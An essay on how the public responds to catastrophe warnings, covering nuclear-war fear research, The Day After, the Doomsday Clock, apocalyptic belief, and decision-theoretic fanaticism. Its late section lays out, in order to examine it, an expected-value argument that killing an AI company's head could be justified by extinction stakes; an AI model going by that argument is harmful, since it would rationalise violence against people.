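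If fear of nuclear war led many people to live for the present, they would save less. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compares twenty wealthy countries between 1981 and 1984 and finds less private saving where more people thought a world war likely. A 10% rise in the share who expected war was associated with a saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. That effect is suspiciously large, and twenty countries are too few to rule out that other differences between them explain it.

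### Numbing and despair

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton offered the best-known explanation for all this inaction. He had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, many of whom described how their feelings shut down amid the dead and dying. He called this psychic numbing, and later argued that the wider public had become numb to the prospect of nuclear war. (This is not the psychophysical numbing that Slovic studied.)

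Lifton's claim is hard to test because people who report little worry may be suppressing their fear or may just have other things on their minds. Kause and colleagues describe one attempt from 1991, in which researchers asked people whether nuclear war was a critical issue, whether they tried to learn about it, and whether they discussed or blocked their feelings about it. Someone who was uninterested would also look numb on most of those questions.

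Therapists did find deep dread in some of their patients, but patients were not typical of the public, just as they are not in the reports of AI anxiety. Fiske concluded that no one had yet done the study the question needed, which was in-depth interviews with a representative sample. She also suspected her colleagues of false consensus, the tendency to assume that others share one's own attitudes. Psychologists who felt the danger keenly could easily believe that everyone else felt it too and was hiding it. She raised the problem again in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987) and warned against assuming that nuclear war should differ from other political issues.

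Joanna Macy, an activist and scholar of Buddhism, built workshops on a similar idea, in which groups of participants voiced their grief and fear for the world. Macy believed that people use up energy suppressing these feelings, and that expressing them frees it for action. By 1983 others were doing this kind of work. Overpeck describes one group, the Day Before, which planned a hundred community forums to "unleash the power trapped behind people's psychic numbing and despair".

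Fiske's review includes no test of such workshops. People who sign up for one have already decided to face the subject, so their enthusiasm afterwards is weak evidence of how the method would affect anyone else. The workshops may still have helped by giving worried people the company that activists tended to have.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scared stiff* (1986) blamed the public's numbness on activists, whose "bombing run" presentations described what a bomb would do to their listeners' own city. The article recommended appealing to anger, love and hope and giving people something to do, but it did not test this advice. A later analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues supports giving people something to do, but not the idea that frightening them backfires.

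### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about people in and around Kansas City before and after a nuclear attack. About 100 million people watched. Psychiatrists' associations had warned of possible harm, and the campaign group Physicians for Social Responsibility had members clear their schedules for the next day to help distressed viewers. Some viewers were badly upset, but hotlines received few calls. In a survey the following night, parents said the film had not upset their children very much, though it upset older children more than younger ones.

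Dozens of researchers had prepared to measure the effects of *The Day After*. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the night of the broadcast, before and after it aired. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. Fiske summarised more than a dozen other studies, many of them unpublished conference papers.

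| What researchers measured | Change after the film | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent thinking about nuclear war | Rose, then faded within weeks | Fiske |
| Expected chance of surviving | Fell | Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Desire to survive | Fell | Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Belief that one's own actions help prevent war | Fell | Schofield and Pavelchak |
| | No effect across studies | Fiske |
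| Intention to take part in antinuclear activity | Rose, most among viewers | Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Views on arms control and defence spending | No effect | Fiske |
| Support for President Reagan | Rose | Crossen and colleagues |

In Schofield and Pavelchak's survey, people felt less able to make a difference but intended to do more, which fits poorly with the extended parallel process model. Most of the action they took was modest. Many called antinuclear groups, mainly for information. Overpeck reports that the White House switchboard needed a day to count its calls, but researchers who looked at calls and letters to the government found no large volume of protest.

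People who had not watched the film changed in many of the same ways as people who had, which suggests that the weeks of publicity caused some of the change. No survey could include a group that had not been exposed to the publicity. Other events may also have contributed, such as the arrival in West Germany that same week of the first of NATO's new American missiles.

The film's failure to change policy views is not very surprising, since most Americans already favoured a mutual freeze and there was little room for support to grow. The film also made no recommendations. According to GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), the Defense Department would help the production only if the script made clear that the Soviets had attacked first, and the producers refused. They also dropped a reference to the new missiles in Europe.

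Viewers therefore supplied their own conclusions. The *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* interviewed two families. One supported a nuclear freeze and thought the film was a slap in the face for complacent people. The other supported deterrence and called it propaganda. Fiske expects that, in general, when an issue becomes prominent, people think more about it and move further in the direction they already leaned. A dramatic warning about AI might likewise make worried people more worried and sceptics more scornful.

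The Reagan administration also offered viewers a conclusion. In a memo posted online by the Reagan Library (2022), someone who had seen the film advised supporters of a strong defence not to quibble about its technical quality or timing, because its impact would make them look petty. Right after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz told ABC's audience that the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, and that preventing it had been American policy for decades. His interview may help explain the rise in support for Reagan, though Crossen and colleagues' surveys could not isolate its effect.

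Other films did not change opinion either. A 1970 documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki made viewers more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but did not change their policy views. In 1987 ABC showed *Amerika*, a series about a Soviet occupation whose troops travel under a United Nations flag. EPPC (1987), a conservative think tank, reported that 49% of a sample thought the UN was doing a good job before the series, and 50% thought so after it.

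### What it did to officials

A film can affect the few people who make decisions without changing public opinion. Reagan wrote that *The Day After* "left me greatly depressed" and that he resolved to see that there was never a nuclear war. According to KION, the media scholar David Craig argues in a book that the film helped end the Cold War. Dawkins (2021) also argues, in *The Pragmatic Interplay Between Media and Political Policy*, that public anxiety reached the White House and led to rapid policy changes.

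Overpeck is more sceptical, and his argument seems stronger. Reagan concluded from the film that he should speed up research on missile defence, which he already favoured, and he went ahead with deploying missiles in Europe. He softened his language towards Moscow in January 1984, but by then he had also received a Pentagon briefing on American war plans, and Soviet commanders had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for an attack. The film may have strengthened his dislike of nuclear war, but it did not change his ideas about how to prevent one.

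### The freeze campaign and the fall in concern

The campaigners who organised viewing parties for *The Day After* did have a proposal, which the defence researcher Randall Forsberg had made in 1980. It called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was simple enough to repeat in a sentence, and because it asked both sides to stop, it was hard to dismiss as surrender.

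Within two years, Catholic bishops and several Protestant churches had endorsed a nuclear freeze, hundreds of thousands of people had marched in New York, and polls showed as many as eight in ten Americans in favour. About as many doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for one in 1983, but the Senate did not, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to one.

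A University of Chicago master's thesis by Powell dates the peak of public fear to 1982, before the film and before the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues began warning that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter". Powell suggests that the public may have reached a saturation point. In a 1992 review of the research, Robert Schatz and Fiske described the "rise and fall" of concern over the 1980s.

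Arms control cannot have started this decline, because concern was already falling when American and Soviet negotiators resumed talks in 1985. Their leaders signed the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 1987. The treaty probably helped to keep concern low, as did the end of the Cold War a few years later. Saturation may explain the earlier fall, but so may Reagan's milder language and the freeze's defeat in the Senate, and I know of no data that distinguish between these explanations.

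The movement's influence on arms control is just as hard to establish. Officials clearly worried about public opinion, and pressure from voters probably made talks more attractive to Reagan before the 1984 election. But the treaty came after the movement had shrunk and Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow in 1985, so nobody can say whether it would have happened without the marches.

In the late 1950s, Americans learned that nuclear tests were spreading radioactive fallout, and their fear led to a campaign against testing. A 1963 treaty moved American, Soviet and British tests underground, which removed the danger parents could most easily picture, fallout in their children's milk. *From Activism to Apathy*, by the historian Paul Boyer, describes how the public then paid little attention to nuclear weapons for most of the next two decades, although the world's stockpile kept growing.

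The test ban and freeze campaigns both kept many people involved for years, while a film with a far larger audience held attention for a few weeks. The obvious difference is that the campaigns asked for something specific that a government could do. This is the best support the nuclear record gives for attaching a clear demand to a warning, but it rests on two episodes, both at times of high tension between the superpowers, and no experiment has separated the effect of the demand from that of the tension. The test ban also shows that winning a narrow demand can end public concern while most of the danger remains. Like the freeze, a pause in AI development such as Sanders proposed is easy to state but raises doubt about whether the other side would comply.

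### Telling people about nuclear winter

In January 2023 Paul Ingram of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk tested a modern version of Sagan's warning in a survey of 3,000 people, half in Britain and half in the United States. Some of them first saw infographics about nuclear winter. All then read fictional news reports of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine and said how the West should respond. Support for nuclear retaliation was 16% lower among Americans who had seen the infographics than among those who had not, and 13% lower among the British.

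Those are relative differences. Fewer than one in five people in either country supported retaliation, so the infographics changed the answers of perhaps three people in a hundred. Still, *The Day After* had less effect on policy views. One possible reason is that few participants had heard much about nuclear winter recently, whereas viewers in 1983 already knew that nuclear war would be horrible. The information was also directly relevant to the choice participants were asked about, because a nuclear winter would harm the country that retaliated. Ingram measured opinions straight after people saw the infographics, so the result doesn't show how long the change lasted or whether anyone acted on it.

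### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has warned of catastrophe since 1947 with its Doomsday Clock, which shows the danger as time left before midnight, not as a probability. In January 2026 the Bulletin's board moved the hands from 89 seconds before midnight to 85, the closest they have ever been. They were still there in late November, when *85 Seconds to Disaster* (Angus, 2026) repeated the warning. The board should announce the next setting in January 2027, according to *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (Talker News, 2026).

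UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) explains that the Clock's hands move according to whether people have taken steps against threats to civilisation. The Clock therefore partly reflects effort, and it can go backwards. In 1991, after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range weapons, the board moved it back to 17 minutes to midnight. This suggests that people can change the outcome, which an extinction estimate alone does not. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) also lists remedies, including renewed American and Russian talks on limiting arsenals, and talks that include China on the use of AI in nuclear command systems.

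The drawback of the Doomsday Clock is that nobody can check its setting. Someone who hears "10%" can at least ask what event the speaker means and by what date. The Bulletin calls the Clock a "metaphor" in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), but WRTV's *Doomsday clock now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) defined midnight as the point at which humans have made the Earth uninhabitable. The distances to midnight don't measure the danger either. The Clock is twelve times closer to midnight than it was in 1991, but no one claims that the danger is twelve times greater.

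Steven Pinker, a psychologist, complained in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that the Doomsday Clock stood further from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in the much calmer year of 2007. This is partly because the crisis lasted only days, while the board that sets the Clock judges longer trends, and partly because the board began to count climate change in 2007. It now also considers biological threats and AI, so people who hear only that the hands have moved cannot tell which danger has grown.

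Every change to the Doomsday Clock since 2017 has moved it closer to midnight, from two and a half minutes to 85 seconds. The board that sets the clock has had to switch from minutes to seconds to keep showing that the danger is growing. Its latest move was four seconds, after a year it described as one of failed leadership.

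## Apocalyptic belief and how it differs from a risk estimate

The scientists behind the Doomsday Clock chose a very old image, the last minutes before the end of the world. People expected that end thousands of years before anyone built a nuclear weapon, and critics of AI warnings often say those who give them belong to the same tradition. Judging that charge requires knowing what apocalyptic belief is and how it differs from a risk estimate such as Hubinger's 10%.

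In popular usage, apocalypticism is the belief that the destruction of the world is likely or impending, according to CenSAMM's dictionary entry *Apocalypticism* (2021). Believers traditionally saw this destruction as part of a divine plan, though people increasingly use the word for secular fears too. Many believers expect something better afterwards. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021) defines millenarianism, or millennialism, as the expectation of a long golden age of peace on earth. In a piece for PBS, the religion scholar Catherine Wessinger calls the belief "catastrophic" when people think a corrupt world must perish before that age can begin, and "progressive" when they are more optimistic about society and human nature.

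### Five differences

| | Typical apocalyptic belief | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The end is coming | The end has some probability by some date |
| Openness to revision | Rests on revelation, scripture or a leader's authority | Should rise or fall with new evidence |
| Cause | God, fate or a fixed course of history | Natural events or human actions |
| Whether people can avert it | Usually not | Depends on what they do |
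| What comes after | Judgment, then a better world for the faithful | Nothing, for humanity |

The last difference is whether humanity survives. Christians have long expected the world as we know it to end, but expected humanity to survive and live with God forever. Torres (2026) argues in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* that Westerners began to accept only in the 19th century that humanity could vanish for good.

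People's beliefs about life after death seem to affect how readily they accept warnings of human extinction. In two studies reported in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues found that people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant than others to an article predicting the end of humanity. In three further studies, however, thoughts of symbolic immortality, such as living on through children or lasting work, made these believers more resistant to scientific evidence for the same prediction.

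### Cases that do not fit

At least one of the AI safety leaders who answered the February 2026 survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment this century at 95%. A probability that high can still be a risk estimate. If a researcher is 95% sure that AI will kill everyone by 2030 but says that an enforced treaty would cut the chance to 40%, she has made a very pessimistic estimate. If she has an explanation for why no conceivable development could lower it, her belief works like a prophecy.

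Her estimate is also easier to refute than a modest one. Suppose a listener gives equal credence to two forecasters, one who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 95% and one who puts it at 1%. If humanity is still here in 2030, the listener's credence in the first forecaster should fall from 50% to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.99) = 4.8%.

If the first forecaster had said 10%, confidence in that forecast would fall only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) = 47.6%. So if humanity survives the next decade, that will be almost no evidence against Hubinger's figure. Critics can fairly complain that this makes it hard to check. Checking it requires looking at earlier events, such as whether alignment methods keep working on stronger models.

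Pew Research Center found that 10% of American adults think Jesus will "definitely or probably" return in their lifetime. Those who answer "probably" admit some doubt, but their belief still differs from a risk estimate if only some kinds of news can change it. Pew also found that 20% of Americans expect Jesus to return after global conditions worsen, while 3% expect him to return after they improve. Someone in the larger group can read every war as a sign that the end is near, and may not count a peace treaty as a sign that it isn't.

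Some believers also think people can prevent the end. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the people repent, and God spares the city. *Avertive Apocalypticism* (Wojcik, 2011) uses its title phrase for beliefs of this kind and contrasts them with the more common "unconditional" ones, in which the catastrophe will come whatever anyone does. An engineer who thinks, for entirely secular reasons, that rivalry between companies makes an AI catastrophe unavoidable is more fatalistic than a woman who prays daily to hold off the end.

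Beliefs about what follows the catastrophe do not cleanly separate religious from secular views either. Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which humans disappear forever, from "final extinction", in which they also leave no worthy successors. Someone who would welcome terminal extinction because superior machines would take our place has a secular belief that ends in a golden age.

Openness to revision distinguishes these cases best. It is also the hardest of the five to observe from outside, because an observer has to ask people what would change their minds and then wait to see whether it does.

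### What Americans believe about the end

Psychologists had mostly measured doomsday belief by asking whether people think the end is near. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, suspected that this left out most of what matters. In six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they developed a questionnaire, the End of World Beliefs Scale. It has 25 items, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), and measures five beliefs:

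- how close the end is
- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much personal influence one has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

The scale thus covers cause, influence and aftermath, but not certainty or openness to revision.

In the preregistered main study, the researchers surveyed 1,409 American adults in mid-2025, including Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Each person read about one randomly chosen type of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological) and said how severe it was, how far they could tolerate its effects, and whether they would support extreme action against it. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, quotes the three actions: devoting 10% of GDP to the risk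 (roughly three times what the country spends on defence), imposing martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order".

In all, 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. That is not an estimate of extinction risk, since people mean different things by the world ending. Billet told DW, for *American apocalypse* (2026), that some mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the physical destruction of the Earth. Recruiting by religion may also have raised the share if it over-represented Muslims, who scored highest on all five beliefs. The figure is also compatible with Coleman, Caviola and colleagues' finding that the median American puts the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, because a minority who are sure of doom would hardly affect the median.

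| Belief about the end | Perceived severity of the risk | Tolerance of the risk | Support for extreme action |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is close | Higher | – | Higher |
| Humans will cause it | Higher | – | Higher |
| God or the supernatural will cause it | – | – | Lower |
| I have influence over it | – | Higher | Higher |
| It will be good | – | Higher | Higher |

Dashes mark pairs with no reported association. The entry for human causes and extreme action is less certain than the others. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* includes it, but *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) links belief in human causes only to perceived severity.

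The top row has the most important result for anyone who issues warnings. People who expected a near end supported more action, when they should have supported less if that belief made them give up. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* quotes Billet saying that such people "care deeply" about the future, whereas earlier research suggested they had stopped planning for it. Support for action seems to depend more on who people think controls the end than on how soon they expect it.

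The result is more reassuring about fatalism than about fanaticism. "Extreme action" includes a large budget as well as martial law and revolution, so the result could mean that people who expect the end soon are more willing to spend public money, to drop ordinary political limits, or both.

This may also help explain why people who think the end will be good nevertheless support extreme action to prevent these risks. Billet and colleagues could not explain this result, and when they checked whether religious fundamentalism or conspiratorial thinking accounted for it, neither did. Some of these people may want the government overthrown to clear the way for a better world, rather than to prevent the risks. That is only a guess, but it fits a study of evangelical students cited in *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a 2026 paper, in which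 the students saw the apocalypse more as a chance of renewal than as outright destruction.

All these results are correlations. Expecting a near end may make people want drastic measures, but people already frightened of nuclear war may also conclude that the end must be near. A general tendency to see threats everywhere could produce both, although the associations remained after the researchers adjusted for neuroticism and conservatism. StudyFinds reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, which is a lot for a survey of attitudes but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The researchers did not observe what participants did, and supporting martial law in a questionnaire has no consequences for the respondent.

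The survey also provides little evidence about AI in particular, because only about 280 people can have answered about technological risks, a category that combined AI with disinformation. Billet sometimes goes beyond his data. For example, he says in UBC Psychology's release that dread of a climate apocalypse "undermines young people's motivation", although his main result, if anything, suggests the opposite.

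### Waiting, averting and attacking

Millenarian movements have responded in similarly varied ways. People who believe that God has fixed the end and will carry it out alone have little to do except prepare themselves and wait. People who believe the end can be averted, such as by prayer or repentance, have a task and so a reason to recruit others to it.

Very few apocalyptic believers turn to violence. Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, stresses that many millennial movements do no harm, and that others get caught up in violence only through their dealings with outsiders. Her earlier book, *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), sorts the groups involved in violence into three types. Fragile groups initiate violence because of internal weaknesses and opposition from the surrounding culture. Assaulted groups come under attack from law enforcement agents who think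 them dangerous. Revolutionary movements have a theology that calls for violence, and Wessinger thinks they could do the most harm.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese movement led by Shoko Asahara, best fits the fragile type, though its ambitions were closer to those of the revolutionary type. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. They had already killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, tried to spread anthrax, and sent a team to Zaire to look for the Ebola virus.

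Asahara predicted a final war. At first he taught that his movement could prevent or soften it if enough people joined, but later he taught that only a remnant would survive. Aum was violent before this change. In 1989, while the movement was still recruiting people to save the world, members murdered a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and baby son, apparently to protect the group from exposure. The subway attack also had a practical motive, because the police were about to raid Aum's buildings.

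Aum expected the end of the world, but so did many groups that prayed and waited. Aum also had a leader whom members would not contradict, a doctrine that killing people could spare the victims bad karma, crimes to hide, and enough money and trained chemists to make weapons. Attacks by people acting alone need a different explanation.

### When the date passes

For decades, people turned to *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, to learn what believers do when the world fails to end. The psychologists and several paid observers had secretly joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife. She said aliens had told her that a flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. No saucers or flood came. Martin then said she had received a new message that God had called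 off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity now eagerly sought converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. People may relieve this discomfort by finding new support for the belief they have invested in.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, checked this account against Festinger's papers, including a recently unsealed box, and against UFO magazines of the time. He found that the group had looked for converts all along. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had announced the prophecy in a magazine in September 1954, and Martin said that her job until the flood was to gather followers. Three days before the predicted date, Riecken wrote in his notes that there was a great deal of proselytising.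 The group dissolved after the prophecy failed. Martin told a magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and none of the 24 books of her later teachings defends the prophecy.

The observers also influenced the group they were studying. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers were due, Riecken mocked her first explanation for their absence and walked out. When he came back and said his doubts were gone, she brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer pretended to receive psychic messages.

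Kelly's evidence about the early recruiting is strong because much of it comes from the researchers' own notes. His claim that belief simply died is weaker. Aaron Gulyas, a historian quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, objects that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed, and that a flawed study does not refute cognitive dissonance. Laughead suggested that perhaps "our spirits" had been lifted, which looks like a mild case of the reinterpretation Festinger predicted, but is far from a group growing more zealous as evidence against its beliefs grows.

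Other researchers who followed such groups, including a Pentecostal one in a study from 1962, mostly found that failed predictions reduced enthusiasm or recruitment. Kelly argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023) that scholars came to think otherwise partly because surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that have disappeared.

The original story has also influenced people who worry about AI. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the most prominent people predicting that AI will kill everyone, relied on the book in a well-known essay. He argued that when a group suffers a setback, its doubters leave first, so those who remain become more extreme. That may still be true of some groups, but Martin's is a poor example because hardly anyone remained.

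### Whether fear of AI is a religion

The investor Marc Andreessen made the charge when he compared the AI risk movement to an apocalypse cult in 2023. 

Some people who warn about AI resemble apocalyptic believers. They expect a being of superhuman power to arrive soon and bring either ruin or paradise, and they ask others to change their lives before it does. There is also a historical connection. *Covid-19 and the Apocalypse* reports the scholar Richard Kyle's view that early secular visions of the end grew out of religious ones.

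A belief's resemblance to apocalyptic prophecy doesn't settle whether it is true. In 1940, a prediction that a single bomb would soon destroy a city with fire from the sky would have sounded biblical, and it came true within five years. The promise that AI will end disease and poverty also resembles progressive millennialism as closely as warnings of AI catastrophe resemble apocalyptic prophecy, so anyone who rejects the warnings because of the resemblance has to reject the promise too.

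The philosopher Neil Levy makes a more careful version of this charge in *Dreaming of the End of the World*. He thinks that people enjoy stories of doom, and that we should therefore worry somewhat that we find predictions of doom more convincing than we should. This is a reason to give less weight to how many people believe a prediction and how widely it spreads, but not to the arguments for it, which we can examine without knowing who enjoys them.

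Levy suggests looking at the kind of evidence believers rely on, whether they act as if they believe their claims, and how many experts agree. He argues that climate scientists do well on all three, while few experts accepted the biologist Paul Ehrlich's failed predictions of mass starvation. He says it is probably too soon to judge the experts who warn about AI.

Their conduct is some evidence that they are sincere. Coxon left Anthropic before any of his equity vested, and he probably would not have given up that money for a story he merely enjoyed. But sincerity is not evidence that a belief is true. Laughead lost his job at Michigan State University for promoting Martin's prediction of a flood that never came.

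### Believing without acting

Levy also doubts that most people who say they believe in doom really do. In a worldwide Ipsos poll from May 2012, 8% of respondents named that December, when the Mayan calendar reset, as the date of the apocalypse. Yet few people seem to have taken out large loans expecting never to repay them. He thinks many were absorbed in make-believe, as viewers can be when they watch a programme about ancient aliens without believing it. He thinks the same is probably true of some people who talk about p(doom).

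This could explain why some voters in The Argument's poll call extinction from AI likely but leave AI off their list of priorities. They might equally be fatalists, and a question about money could help tell the two apart. A fatalist who sincerely expects to die within ten years has no reason to write to a legislator but a good reason to stop paying into her pension. Someone enjoying a story would not write to a legislator either, but would keep paying into a pension.

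A test of whether people act on their beliefs about extinction has to account for the probability they assign to it. A person who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% still has a 90% chance of needing most of her savings, so she should keep paying into her pension much as before. Living an ordinary life is not evidence that she is insincere.

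## The argument that extinction stakes justify any means

Critics of AI warnings sometimes propose a harsher test of sincerity than pension contributions. If people really thought AI could kill everyone, they say, those people would already be attacking AI companies. The critics mean this as a reason to doubt the warnings, but a frightened reader could take it as a case for violence. Both uses depend on the same argument:

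1. Human extinction would be immensely bad.
2. The right act is whichever one has the highest expected value.
3. Some forbidden act, such as killing the head of an AI company, would lower the chance of extinction a little.
4. So that act is right.

Under this argument, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction can justify an act because the stakes are so large. If the act lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saves, on average, 8,000 of the eight billion people alive today. Killing one person, or even a thousand, to achieve that then seems justified.

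Counting future generations makes the number of lives at stake far larger. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad quotes Nick Bostrom's estimate that extinction would mean the loss of at least 10^16 (ten quadrillion) lives, even if people never settled in space. In expected value, a one-in-a-million chance of saving them equals saving ten billion lives, more than the world's present population.

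Thorstad argues that such values are inflated, partly because of how they treat risks that add up over time. If every century carries a 20% chance of extinction, humanity will complete four more centuries on average (0.8 / 0.2). Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, raises that to five. Eliminating the whole 20% therefore gains one century of human life, or roughly ten billion lives. To reach quadrillions, we have to assume that the danger will soon become very small and stay that way, which is hard to assume for someone who expects many serious threats to human survival.

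The correction lowers the numbers but doesn't refute the argument, because 8,000 expected lives still outweigh one. Few people would deny that extinction would be immensely bad, so the error must be in the rule about expected value or in the claim that the act would help.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous payoff leads to strange conclusions outside AI too. In Bostrom's (2009) short dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In return, he promises to use magic the next day to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, which makes the promise worth 100 happy days on average. He maximises expected value and thinks the money in the wallet is worth one happy day, so he hands over the wallet. Yudkowsky gave this kind of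 problem its name.

Pascal gives a good reply earlier in the dialogue. The more the mugger promises, the less likely Pascal thinks he is to deliver. If Pascal's doubt grows as fast as the promises do, no promise will be large enough to persuade him.

In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that humanity will die of a plague unless he buys the stranger a pint, because the brewery also makes vaccines and is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant gives this a one-in-a-quadrillion chance. The stranger doesn't have to promise anything extravagant, because published estimates suggest that ten quadrillion people could live on Earth in future. Buying the pint would therefore save ten lives on average. The stranger adds that every action has some tiny chance of causing or preventing extinction, so the descendant will have to apply the same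 reasoning to everything he does, and might even have to commit murder.

The descendant objects that he can invent an equally far-fetched story in which the opposite action saves humanity, so the chances should cancel out. The stranger answers that the chances are unlikely to cancel exactly. The stranger is right, but neither of them has any idea which chance is larger.

### Why some philosophers accept fanaticism

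Someone who accepts the mugger's reasoning is a fanatic in the decision-theoretic sense. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives a more serious example. A donor with $2,000 can save one life for certain by paying for malaria nets, or she can fund research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. A fanatic funds the research, even if the chance of success is one in 10^100.

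Wilkinson agrees that this sounds wrong, but he doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are very reliable. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one-in-100 chance of a false match as when the chance was one in a million. His main argument is that every alternative to fanaticism is worse.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) open *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* with a story that shows the difficulty. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, which seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps going, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability below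 one in 10^21, and you die that night.

Each trade looked sensible, but together they were a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of these unattractive features:

- *Recklessness*, which is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. The theory prefers an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain to any sure thing, however good.
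- *Timidity*. At some point the theory allows you to refuse a trade that cuts the probability by a sliver, however much larger the prize becomes.
- *Non-transitivity*. The theory holds that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

### What it costs to avoid fanaticism

Anyone who wants to avoid recklessness without giving up transitivity has to be timid. One way to be timid is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. This deals with both muggers. But any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into countless slightly different decades, each with a tiny probability, so if we ignore tiny probabilities, we might ignore them all.

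Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of a prospect. The repaired rule can still prefer a trivial gain to an astronomical one that is very slightly less likely, because a chance just above the cut-off counts while one just below it counts for almost nothing.

Ignoring tiny probabilities to prevent fanaticism can also lead to fatalism. Each of the million campaigners in the earlier example lowered the risk by only one in 50 million, so if they all ignored chances below one in a million, nobody would campaign. Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that discounting small probabilities does not remove the case for caring about the distant future.

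Another way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value, so that each extra good life adds less than the one before. The limit would stop quadrillions of future people from outweighing everything else. But how close the world is to the limit depends on everything that has ever happened. If remote galaxies have contained enough flourishing lives, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value. Wilkinson similarly objects that a donor might have to study ancient Egypt before choosing a charity.

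Beckstead and Thomas also have an argument against timidity in general. A timid theory might rank a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people. Suppose the first prospect is changed so that, when it pays out, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise. That is surely better. Changing those numbers to 100,000 and 998 improves it again. After a thousand such steps, the prospect is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise nothing. On the timid theory, this is no better than the original prospect, even though each step was an improvement.

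In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds neither Beckstead and Thomas's argument nor Wilkinson's persuasive, because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism itself. Still, each side can point to something absurd in the other's position, and I doubt that calling the argument for forbidden acts fanatical is enough to dismiss it.

The debate is about which prospects are better, though, and that doesn't settle what anyone should do. Beckstead and Thomas think people should often choose the best prospect, but they don't commit to the view that people always should.

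### Why estimates near 10% do not need the theory

All of this concerns probabilities of around one in a million or far smaller, but ordinary prudence is enough to make a risk near 10% urgent.

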